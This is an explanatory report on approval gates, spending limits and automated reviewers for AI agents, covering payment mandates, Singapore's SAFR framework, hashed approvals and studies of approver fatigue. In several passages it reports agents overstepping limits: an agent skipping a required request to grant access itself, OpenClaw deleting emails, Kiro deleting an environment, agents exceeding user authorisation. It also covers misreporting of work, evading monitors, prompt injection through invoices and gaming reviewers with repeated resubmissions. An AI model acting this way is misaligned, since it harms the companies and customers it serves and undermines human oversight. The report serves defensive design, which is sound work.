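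A company can enforce a limit with or without telling the agent about it. An agent that knows the limit can ask for approval early, but it can also plan around the limit, for example by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on coding agents that keeps the enforced cap the same and varies whether the agent is told about it, with a placebo for comparison. It measures the chance of solving the task, the number of tokens used and the consistency between runs. None of these measures would detect splitting, so a company that plans to disclose a payment limit should test for that itself.

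### Budgets shared by several agents

Several agents can together exceed a limit while each stays within its own authority. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer-service department in which five agents dealt in turn with the same customer, handling support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent could pay compensation up to a set limit, and a finance agent reviewed larger requests. Company policy also capped the total that one customer could receive.

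In such a department, every payment can be within its agent's own limit while the total exceeds the cap, and the finance agent never receives a request that it could refuse. In experiments on several kinds of workflow, Ma and colleagues found that actions reasonable for a single agent repeatedly broke rules meant for the whole organisation. They designed the simulations to expose such failures, so the results don't show how often these happen in real companies. The customer-service agents had tools for checking both the policy and the customer's earlier payments, but an agent can neglect to use a tool, so the cap is safer if the payment software enforces it.

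*Global Coherence* (2026) proves mathematically that agents can exceed a shared budget even when each one correctly checks its own payment against it. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each can correctly conclude that a payment of 6 fits the budget, but if both pay, they spend 12. The paper offers two remedies. The agents can use a common ledger that checks the total before every payment, or each can have a fixed quota, with the quotas adding up to the budget. Quotas are simpler but less flexible, because a busy agent can't use what an idle one has left.

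Even a common ledger can fail if several agents consult it at the same time. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning a budget, demonstrates this with a program in which several agents share 60 units and each expects to need 31. The program checks the budget before an agent calls the language model but records the cost only afterwards. All the agents can therefore pass the check while the ledger still shows nothing spent. Reserving the money first prevents this. For a $900 payment, the steps would be:

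1. The ledger briefly blocks all other changes, confirms that $900 is available and deducts it.
2. The payment system sends the money.
3. If the payment fails or costs less than expected, the ledger returns the difference.

Fixed quotas would also keep the total under 60 units, but dividing those units among three agents would give each only 20. No agent could then start a task expected to need 31, although the common budget had enough for one such task.

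An agent that can create helper agents could multiply its budget by creating more of them. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, prevents this by taking each helper's allowance out of the budget of the agent that created it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave its helper minus $100 would have ended up with $100 more. The next release corrected this. Companies should test their own limits with negative and other unusual amounts before an agent or an attacker does.

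### Singapore's framework for finance

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, it developed the framework with eight companies, among them HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out the parts, which would handle a payment from the invented agent roughly as follows:

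1. The agent's proposal arrives in a "governance envelope", a record of the intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a register.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply from a controls repository, which holds the institution's policies, regulatory requirements and any mandates from users.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with those rules. It then denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it proceed under observation.
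5. An audit log records the decision in a form that makes later tampering evident.

Limits belong in the controls repository. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists exposure limits among the repository's fixed rules, alongside less predictable checks such as the quality of the evidence. The engine also considers reversibility, the amount at stake, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity and whether the action is unusual. A $900 payment to a familiar supplier might therefore run automatically. The same payment might be sent to a person for approval if the supplier were new, or if the agent had already spent $49,500 of a $50,000 daily limit.

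Boksic argues that SAFR depends on records of traffic between programs. His employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but it rests on a weakness that the white paper acknowledges. An attacker who controls an agent could make it submit a false but consistent account of its steps. Value limits are less vulnerable because the system can read the amount and account number from the payment instruction and ignore the agent's explanation.

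Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the framework. The agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer for cumulative limits because the total then doesn't depend on the agent reporting every payment.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. However, PYMNTS reports that MAS told Singapore's parliament on 5 August that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it is still finalising, cover agents. The MAS announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), mentions uses in payments, wealth management and client services. It gives no figures for errors or losses, so the argument for SAFR still depends on its design.

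### Spending mandates signed in advance

A customer who does not want to approve each purchase can give an agent a payment mandate, an authorisation that sets terms for payments the agent has yet to choose. *When AI Agents Pay*, Ruggle's briefing on Swiss law, gives the example of an instruction to book a suitable hotel in Geneva next week for no more than CHF 700. The agent chooses the hotel and the price within that limit, whereas a standing order, which also authorises payments in advance, fixes the amount, the recipient and the dates.

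In May 2026, Mastercard and three Swiss partners completed what Ruggle calls the first authenticated purchase by an agent in Switzerland. He thinks the mandate will replace the individual payment instruction as the main point of legal control. An agent has no legal personality, so it is difficult to decide when a payment it chose counts as the customer's own instruction.

One scheme built on this idea is the Agent Payments Protocol, in which, by Boksic's account, users sign mandates to delegate authority. For the Geneva hotel, a signed mandate could work like this:

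1. The customer sets the city, the dates, the maximum price and the number of bookings, and signs these terms digitally.
2. The agent chooses a hotel and submits the payment together with the mandate.
3. The payment provider verifies the signature, which confirms that nobody has altered the terms, and compares the booking with them.
4. If the booking fits, the provider pays and marks the mandate as used. If it doesn't, the provider refuses or asks the customer.

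The number of bookings matters as much as the price. If the only limit were a cap of CHF 700 on each booking, the agent could book three hotels at CHF 600 each without breaking the terms.

Das (2026) points out in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, an informational draft by an independent inventor, that a stored mandate or a signed message can be genuine while the payment is wrong. In the Geneva example, software can check the price, the city and the dates, but it would struggle to check whether the hotel is "suitable", so a noisy room at CHF 690 would pass. The mandate limits the loss from that mistake to CHF 700, but preventing it would require the customer to approve the exact booking.

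The cap also works only if someone can enforce it. According to The Business Times, banks have little way to tell which agent is acting for a customer or what mandate it has. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to accounts, and MAS is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could let agents transact securely. Where a bank can't read the mandate, the customer has to rely on the limits the bank applies to the account.

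## The approval request: what is shown, what is authorised and what enforces it

A spending mandate leaves the details to the agent, which is why the mandate in the Geneva example could not rule out a noisy room. An approval gate can be more exact if the approver accepts one particular action and the system carries out only that action. A request to "pay the outstanding invoices" is not specific enough, because the agent would still choose the recipients and amounts after approval. UT Austin's lecture makes the same objection to the request "approve deployment".

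### From proposal to receipt

Suppose the invented agent wants to pay a supplier's invoice for $20,000. The steps below follow the UT Austin lecture, except that a separate process makes the payment. That change comes from *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update by Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies.

1. The agent prepares a record of the payment, with the supplier, account number, amount, invoice and date. The record also lists conditions that must hold, for example that nobody has already paid the invoice. No money moves yet.
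2. Software checks that the record is complete, that the supplier and invoice exist, and that company policy lets this agent propose such a payment.
3. The approver reads the record and accepts it.
4. The system stores the approval with the approver's identity, an expiry time, a single-use number and a fingerprint of the record.
5. Just before paying, the system computes the fingerprint again and rechecks the conditions.
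6. A payment process that the agent doesn't control sends the money once and marks the approval as used.
7. The system writes a receipt that links the approval to the bank's reference number and to what actually happened.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from the record. The same record always produces the same string, and changing one digit of the account number produces a different one. UT Austin's examples use the formula SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to construct a second record with the same fingerprint. An agent that could edit the stored approval could replace the old fingerprint with a new one, so approvals must be stored where the agent can't write.

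The policy check in step 2 spares the approver from reading requests that the company would never allow. In UT Austin's example, an agent submits grades in the right format for real students on a real course, and the system still rejects the request because agents may not publish grades.

The receipt should draw on the bank's records because an agent can be wrong about its own work, as the Replit agent was about the data it had erased. Vuppala adds that an approved action may still not have its intended effect. In his example, an employee gets permission to view a dashboard but can't open it because she lacks a licence. Similarly, a payment can leave the company's account and never reach the supplier.

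### A bank account that changes after approval

At 10:00 the approver accepts the $20,000 payment to an account ending in 4471. At 10:02 somebody replaces that account number in the supplier's file. At 10:05 the payment process picks up the job.

If the agent now submits a record with the new number, the fingerprints differ and the payment stops. But if the approved record names only "supplier 208", and the payment software looks up the account when it pays, the record hasn't changed, so the fingerprint still matches and $20,000 goes to the new account.

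One remedy is to put the account number in the record and pay that number without looking it up again. This would stop a thief from diverting the payment, but the payment might bounce if the supplier really had closed its old account. A better remedy is to add a condition that the supplier's file still shows the account the approver saw. If the file has changed, the payment stops and someone can telephone the supplier. UT Austin's rule for such cases is to prepare a new request and never extend the old approval to cover it. The edit to the supplier's file also needs its own approval.

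Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes a similar case, in which an employee uses a face scan to approve an order for machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky, a consultant, would cancel the approval after any material change. A fingerprint of the request's data is cruder, because any change to the fields it covers cancels the approval, so designers have to choose those fields carefully. If they include the payment's description, correcting a spelling mistake will send the request back to the approver, but if they omit the account number, a thief can change it without cancelling the approval.

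None of this helps if the thief edits the supplier's file at 9:58. The approver would then see the false account and might accept it. If so, the matching fingerprint would prove only that the company had paid the account the approver accepted.

### Europe's rule on exact payments

EU law already ties a customer's authentication to a particular payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which a payment provider checks at least two of something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The check produces a code that the provider may accept only once. For remote electronic payments, the regulation also requires what it calls dynamic linking, which means the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and any change to either cancels the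 code.

The rule for batches is looser. One code can cover several payments if it is specific to their total and the payees. On that wording, the code might remain valid if the sums due to two suppliers were swapped, because the total and the payees would not change. A company that approves its agent's payments in batches should therefore fingerprint every line.

A company also can't assume that its bank applies the rule. The regulation lets providers skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure.

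The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a replacement law, the new Payment Services Regulation, on 29 October 2026, and that the European Parliament had not yet adopted the texts in mid-November. The regulation would require transfers through more providers to pass a check of the payee's name against the account identifier. In the example above, this check might expose the thief's account if it was in another name.

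The new law may also limit how freely agents can shop. Merchants can sometimes collect a payment, such as a subscription fee, without authenticating the customer again. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the Council's text would not allow this for a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request, but could still allow it when the customer has given a standing mandate to the merchant itself. This is one commentator's reading of a law that Parliament has not yet adopted.

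### Expiry, retries, refusals and silence

An approval should expire because the facts behind it can change, and nobody can list every relevant fact as a condition. The approval in UT Austin's example lasts 15 minutes, and Tsipursky mentions five. Neither cites evidence for its figure. In the example the account changed after two minutes, so a payment at 10:03 would fall within either limit and still go wrong. Expiry therefore can't replace the recheck. A company that sends all its payments in one evening run would need a longer window and depend even more on the recheck.

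The single-use number stops the agent from submitting the approved record twice and paying $40,000, an error the fingerprint would miss because it would match both times. But a strict rule against repeats causes trouble when a connection fails. If the bank receives the instruction but its reply is lost, the payment process cannot determine whether to try again. Vuppala's solution lets the same caller repeat an identical request and get back the original tracking number without creating a second request. A bank could do the same by recognising the payment's reference number, so that a retry would find the first payment instead of making another.

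When an approver refuses a request, a reason such as "The amount doesn't match the purchase order" helps an honest agent correct its mistake. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the automated reviewer gives a reason for each refusal and tells the agent to look for a safer path without evading the block. The agent can then usually recover from a wrongful refusal with one retry. UT Austin suggests that a blocked action should also produce a description of what the system found and a revised proposal, but nobody has yet implemented this.

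A compromised agent could also use the reasons for a refusal to change whatever the approver objected to, and keep resubmitting until a request passed. Any resubmission should show the earlier refusals, and the system should stop the agent after a set number of refusals, as Claude Code does. If Claude Code reaches that limit while running without a screen and with no one to ask, it shuts the process down.

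An approval request may go unanswered. AWS warns that an approval system without time limits can leave agents waiting indefinitely, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. UT Austin is stricter about the default and says an approver's absence must never count as permission. The two agree on payments, where the safe default is to wait because a late fee costs less than a fraud. The decision is harder when an agent is defending a company against a cyberattack, because waiting could let the damage spread. The company could decide in advance that, if no one responds, the agent may disconnect a server, which staff can reconnect, but may not erase it. UT Austin also allows an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards.

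An attacker can exploit a backup reviewer by sending a fraudulent request while the usual approver is on holiday, so that it reaches somebody who doesn't know the supplier.

### Why the gate must sit outside the model

An instruction to ask first is only text in the model's input, which the model can misread, ignore or lose. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses earlier text to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone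 and had to run to the computer.

The accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who believed the agent had deleted the whole inbox. Yue's posts are the main evidence, and she hadn't fully worked out the cause. Afterwards the agent told her it had saved a hard rule to get explicit approval before acting. But the new rule was more text for the same model to read. A gate in the email software would block any delete command without a valid approval, whatever the model remembered.

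In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should decide at each tool call whether the action is authorised. They connect this to the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Prompt injection is a version of this problem. For example, malicious instructions in an invoice can lead an agent to make a payment using the authority its company gave it. A check outside the model can block the payment even if the model doesn't detect the injection.

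*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes one such design, in which every tool call passes through a gateway. The gateway checks the call's format, the user's permissions, the part of the business it affects, its risk and whether it duplicates an earlier call. Medium- and high-risk calls wait for a person to approve them, and pending requests survive a system restart. Pan and Hou report that 0.5% of executions in their own commercial platform involved an unreviewed risk error, and claim that agents cannot bypass the gateway. That claim holds only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent with a command line and a stored bank password, for example, could pay a supplier without using the gateway.

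Vuppala's team built an assistant to file requests for access to company data. In a test, when a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala's answer is to keep the credential that changes permissions in a separate service, which reads what to grant from the approved record and takes no input from the agent. The agent's own connection can only look up permissions. For the invented payments agent, the equivalent is to give the bank credentials only to the payment process.

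### Proving that a person approved

If an agent can press its own approve button, the approval record doesn't show that a human approved the action. An agent that operates a web browser could press the button on a computer where the approver is already logged in, so the proof of approval has to be something the agent can't produce.

For higher-risk requests, Vuppala recommends a passkey or a biometric check with a test that a live person is present. A passkey is a cryptographic key, usually stored on a phone or computer, that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Tsipursky reports that the business software maker Oracle announced plans on 28 October 2026 to let companies require biometric verification for sensitive operations by agents. He also mentions the emerging Human Approval and Presence Specification, which is intended to link proof of a live person to their approval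 of a particular action.

Most of this advice comes from people with products or consulting to sell, and neither Vuppala nor Tsipursky gives figures on how well the methods work. The underlying argument is still sound, though Tsipursky notes its main limitation: a face scan shows who was present, not what they agreed to. The system has to tie the scan or passkey to the fingerprint of the action, or an agent could obtain a genuine tap for one payment and use it to authorise another.

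The screen can also be a weak point. If the agent controls the approver's laptop, it could display a $200 payment while requesting approval for $20,000. The European Commission's regulation addresses a similar danger from hacked devices by requiring providers to protect the information the payer sees and to ensure that a breach of one authentication element doesn't compromise the others. The simplest protection is a separate approval channel. The payment system sends the amount and account number directly to the approver's phone, which the agent can't reach, and the approver accepts there.

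Companies can test these controls before relying on them. Tsipursky proposes a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes one term. The company would check whether the employee notices, whether the system cancels the approval and whether investigators can reconstruct the events.

### What a bare "allow this action?" hides

Approving an action lends the agent a power it doesn't have by itself, such as the right to draw on the company's account. An approver who sees only "allow this action?" can't tell whose power that is, how far it extends or how long it lasts. Surapani and colleagues propose that the system establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task and within what limits, and the approver needs much the same information.

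In Vuppala's example, Emily asks her assistant to get her access to a dashboard. She doesn't say how, so the assistant could use an administrator's account, which could also open everyone else's data. In his design, the system converts her sentence into a narrow permission, which Emily confirms, to submit one request for viewing access to one dashboard.

For the $20,000 payment, a useful request might contain the following:

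| What the approver needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| The exact effect | $20,000 from the main company account to supplier 208, account ending 4471 |
| The authority lent | The finance team's right to make payments, for this payment only |
| Anything unusual | First payment above $10,000 to this supplier |
| The evidence | The original invoice and purchase order |
| The way back | A recall, which may fail |
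| The time limit | 15 minutes after approval |

Tsipursky would also give the approver a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. If the only choices are "approve" and "cancel", an approver who is unsure has no suitable option.

The wording of a request matters even when the system binds each approval to an exact action. Binding stops a careless yes from authorising anything else, but the approver can still say yes to the wrong action. Too much detail is also a problem, because people skim long requests, particularly when they have many to get through. The table's six lines are probably near the limit for a routine payment.

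### Whether to show the agent's reasoning

AWS advises companies to give reviewers a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions, so that they can decide quickly. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated reviewer sees a request, because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

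When Anthropic tested the alternatives on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the reviewer did worse if it could read the agent's messages and tool results. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic therefore kept showing the reviewer the user's messages along with the tool calls.

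The final version still misses 17% of those 52 actions, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Removing the agent's prose doesn't prevent that mistake, because the misleading words came from the user.

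Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's tools from the reviewer, so if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

This evidence comes from an AI reviewer on a small test set, and people may respond differently. A human approver can gain more from the agent's explanation because they can check it. If the explanation is "The supplier emailed us its new bank details", an experienced approver would recognise a common fraud and phone the supplier. Without it, they would see only an account number and would lose the chance to notice that the agent had misunderstood its task. But an agent can write a fluent justification for a bad payment as easily as for a good one, and an approver who reads it first may look only for facts that fit.

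AWS reports no test of its advice. For payments, the best compromise is probably to show the approver facts that software has taken directly from the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's file, and to let them open the agent's explanation after forming a first opinion. The screen should label the explanation as the agent's claim. Software should also produce the impact assessment, for the same reason that it should set the tier. A separate monitor can read all of the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic considers a useful additional way to catch bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

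### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage involving Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, interrupted a customer-facing system at the company's cloud business, AWS, for 13 hours. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

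According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. The newspaper also reported another outage, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputed this the next day. It blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by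 default asks for authorisation before it acts.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The 13-hour figure and the reported decision to delete it therefore rest on the Financial Times's anonymous sources.

The two explanations are largely compatible. A misconfigured role would explain how the agent could delete the environment, and a missing approval would explain why no second person knew about the deletion beforehand. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, which is a reason to require approval for the deletion whoever proposes it. Kiro's default prompt would have been a weak substitute for that approval, because the person answering it could have been the same engineer whose excessive permissions the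 agent was using. Nobody has reported whether the prompt appeared. A request that named the environment, listed the services that depended on it and went to somebody else would have had a better chance of stopping the deletion.

Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Reviewing access is also less exact than reviewing an action. A colleague who approves an engineer's access to a production system for an hour hasn't approved everything an agent might do there with the engineer's permissions.

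A separate dispute over outages at Amazon's online shop followed in March. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said AI was involved in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

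## Approver fatigue: evidence and remedies

Amazon's rule that a colleague must approve access to production systems helps only if the colleague notices when something is wrong. The calculations so far assume that a careful approver catches 60% of the hypothetical agent's wrong actions. In experiments, people who approve agents' actions have often done worse, and in the largest study they refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Approver fatigue, the fall in an approver's catch rate as requests accumulate, explains only part of this poor performance.

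### Why approvers miss bad requests

One cause is habituation. People who have accepted the same kind of prompt many times start to click without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called this a core weakness of approval prompts in their responses to a US government consultation. Habituation depends on how many prompts a person has seen, regardless of their content.

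People also overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested people on searches similar to those for knives in luggage or tumours in X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

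Performance in that game seems to depend on how often each kind of item appears. About 0.5% of the invented agent's requests are wrong, but a forged change of bank details might appear only once in several thousand requests. An approver who is good at spotting duplicate invoices could still miss the forgery.

Telling approvers to concentrate is unlikely to stop them missing rare problems. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for rare things. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. Finding a shape in a picture differs from checking an invoice, so the percentages won't apply to payments. But trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend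 to miss rare targets, so expertise doesn't remove the problem.

The remaining cause is automation bias, which tends to grow when an agent has usually been right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

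Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they failed to fix a defect and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop is consistent with an earlier interview in which one person said they stopped paying attention once the agent was doing a good job.

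These causes need different remedies. Sending fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but it won't make bad requests more common among those that remain, and it won't stop an approver from trusting an agent with a good record.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares human approval with the company's automated reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester accepted it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

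| | Human testers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Refused when the other side accepted | 6 | 800 |
| Refusal rate early in a session | About 17% | Same throughout |
| Refusal rate after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | Same throughout |

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but testers who saw the command early still accepted it about 83% of the time, so most of the failure was present before many prompts had accumulated. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

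Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people rather than following one person through a session. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show each command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Testers who saw the command later had also seen the agent behave well for longer, so over-trust could have contributed as much as habituation.

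The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify replacing approval prompts as the default setting. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command destroyed something. Anthropic also does not report how often either side refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

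An earlier Anthropic test, from March 2026, provides part of the missing figure. The reviewer in that test wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. As the last section described, it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The August miss rate was 11%, but this does not prove that the reviewer improved, because with only 52 cases the true rate in March could have been between about 9% and 30%.

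The kind of action probably matters more than the difference in rates. The August commands were designed to be obviously dangerous, while the March cases came from agents that went too far while helping with a task. Some of the March cases entered the test set because an employee had refused them, so a careful person had caught actions that the reviewer might miss. In March, Anthropic called its reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

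### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. If 1% of requests are bad, even a perfect approver accepts 99%, and a careless approver could have a lower rate by refusing sound requests.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do refuse when they have a reason to. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a routine command to list files gives them little to disagree with. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects the type of request as well as how carefully people review it.

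The settings people choose are better evidence that approval prompts wear them down. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A company that relies on an approval gate has to make sure its staff can't turn it off when they get tired of it.

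Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

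This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own approval mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is overall. Anthropic's grades came from a model, and its grades for severity or consent may differ from the judgments of the people affected.

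### What a low catch rate does to the value of a review

The catch rates in Anthropic's study would change which of the hypothetical agent's payments are worth reviewing. The table assumes the agent's usual 50 reviews a day.

| Catch rate | A review pays for itself above | Average time between catches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (careful approver) | $2,667 | 7 working days |
| 17% (early in a session) | About $9,400 | 24 working days |
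| 5% (after 50 prompts) | $32,000 | 80 working days |

At 5%, reviewing a $20,000 payment costs $8 and prevents an expected loss of $5. Companies should not copy these figures into their own rules, because how testers click through coding prompts is a poor guide to how accountants check invoices. But the figures do show that two companies could get very different protection from the same tiers and limits, depending on a number that few companies have measured.

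### Sending fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. In its model, the second can be less safe because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The paper tests this by modelling a reviewer who gets tired, not by observing real reviewers.

This could happen with the invented agent. Suppose its approver catches 17% of the wrong requests among the first 50 each day and 5% after that. If the company adds the 250 small payments to the same queue as the usual 50 requests, in random order, the average catch rate drops from 17% to 7%.

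If a wrong action costs $500 among the small payments and $20,000 among the rest, the extra reviews prevent about $44 a day in small losses but let through about $500 a day more in large ones. Even this estimate is generous to the extra reviews, because the approver would have just over a minute and a half per request instead of eight minutes.

However, fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all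 seven that overreached. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

| Approval method | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions accepted when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 10 | 46% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

The rarity of prompts that deserved refusal can't explain the result in the second group, where seven of the ten did. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes were probably too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't show how much fewer prompts would help a person who faces hundreds. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to let the assistant do.

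The third group did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. The 67% figure is slightly inflated, because people who chose "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it. But the whole group still blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so an access control is better for anything the agent should never do.

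### Letting software review first

An automated reviewer can reduce the number of requests a person sees and increase the proportion of bad ones among them. Anthropic's March version works in two stages. A fast filter that errs on the side of blocking misses 6.6% of overreaching actions and flags 8.5% of sound ones. A slower stage then reconsiders the flagged actions, which prevents most wrongful refusals but raises the miss rate to 17%.

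A company could use only the fast filter and send everything it flags to a person. If the filter performed as well on the invented agent's 300 daily payments and bank-detail changes as Anthropic's does on code, it would flag about 27 requests a day, including 1.4 wrong ones. Wrong requests would then make up 5% of the approver's queue instead of 0.5%. With a 60% catch rate, the approver would stop about 0.84 of them a day for $215, plus the cost of the filter. Reviewing all 300 requests by hand would stop 0.9 a day and cost $2,400.

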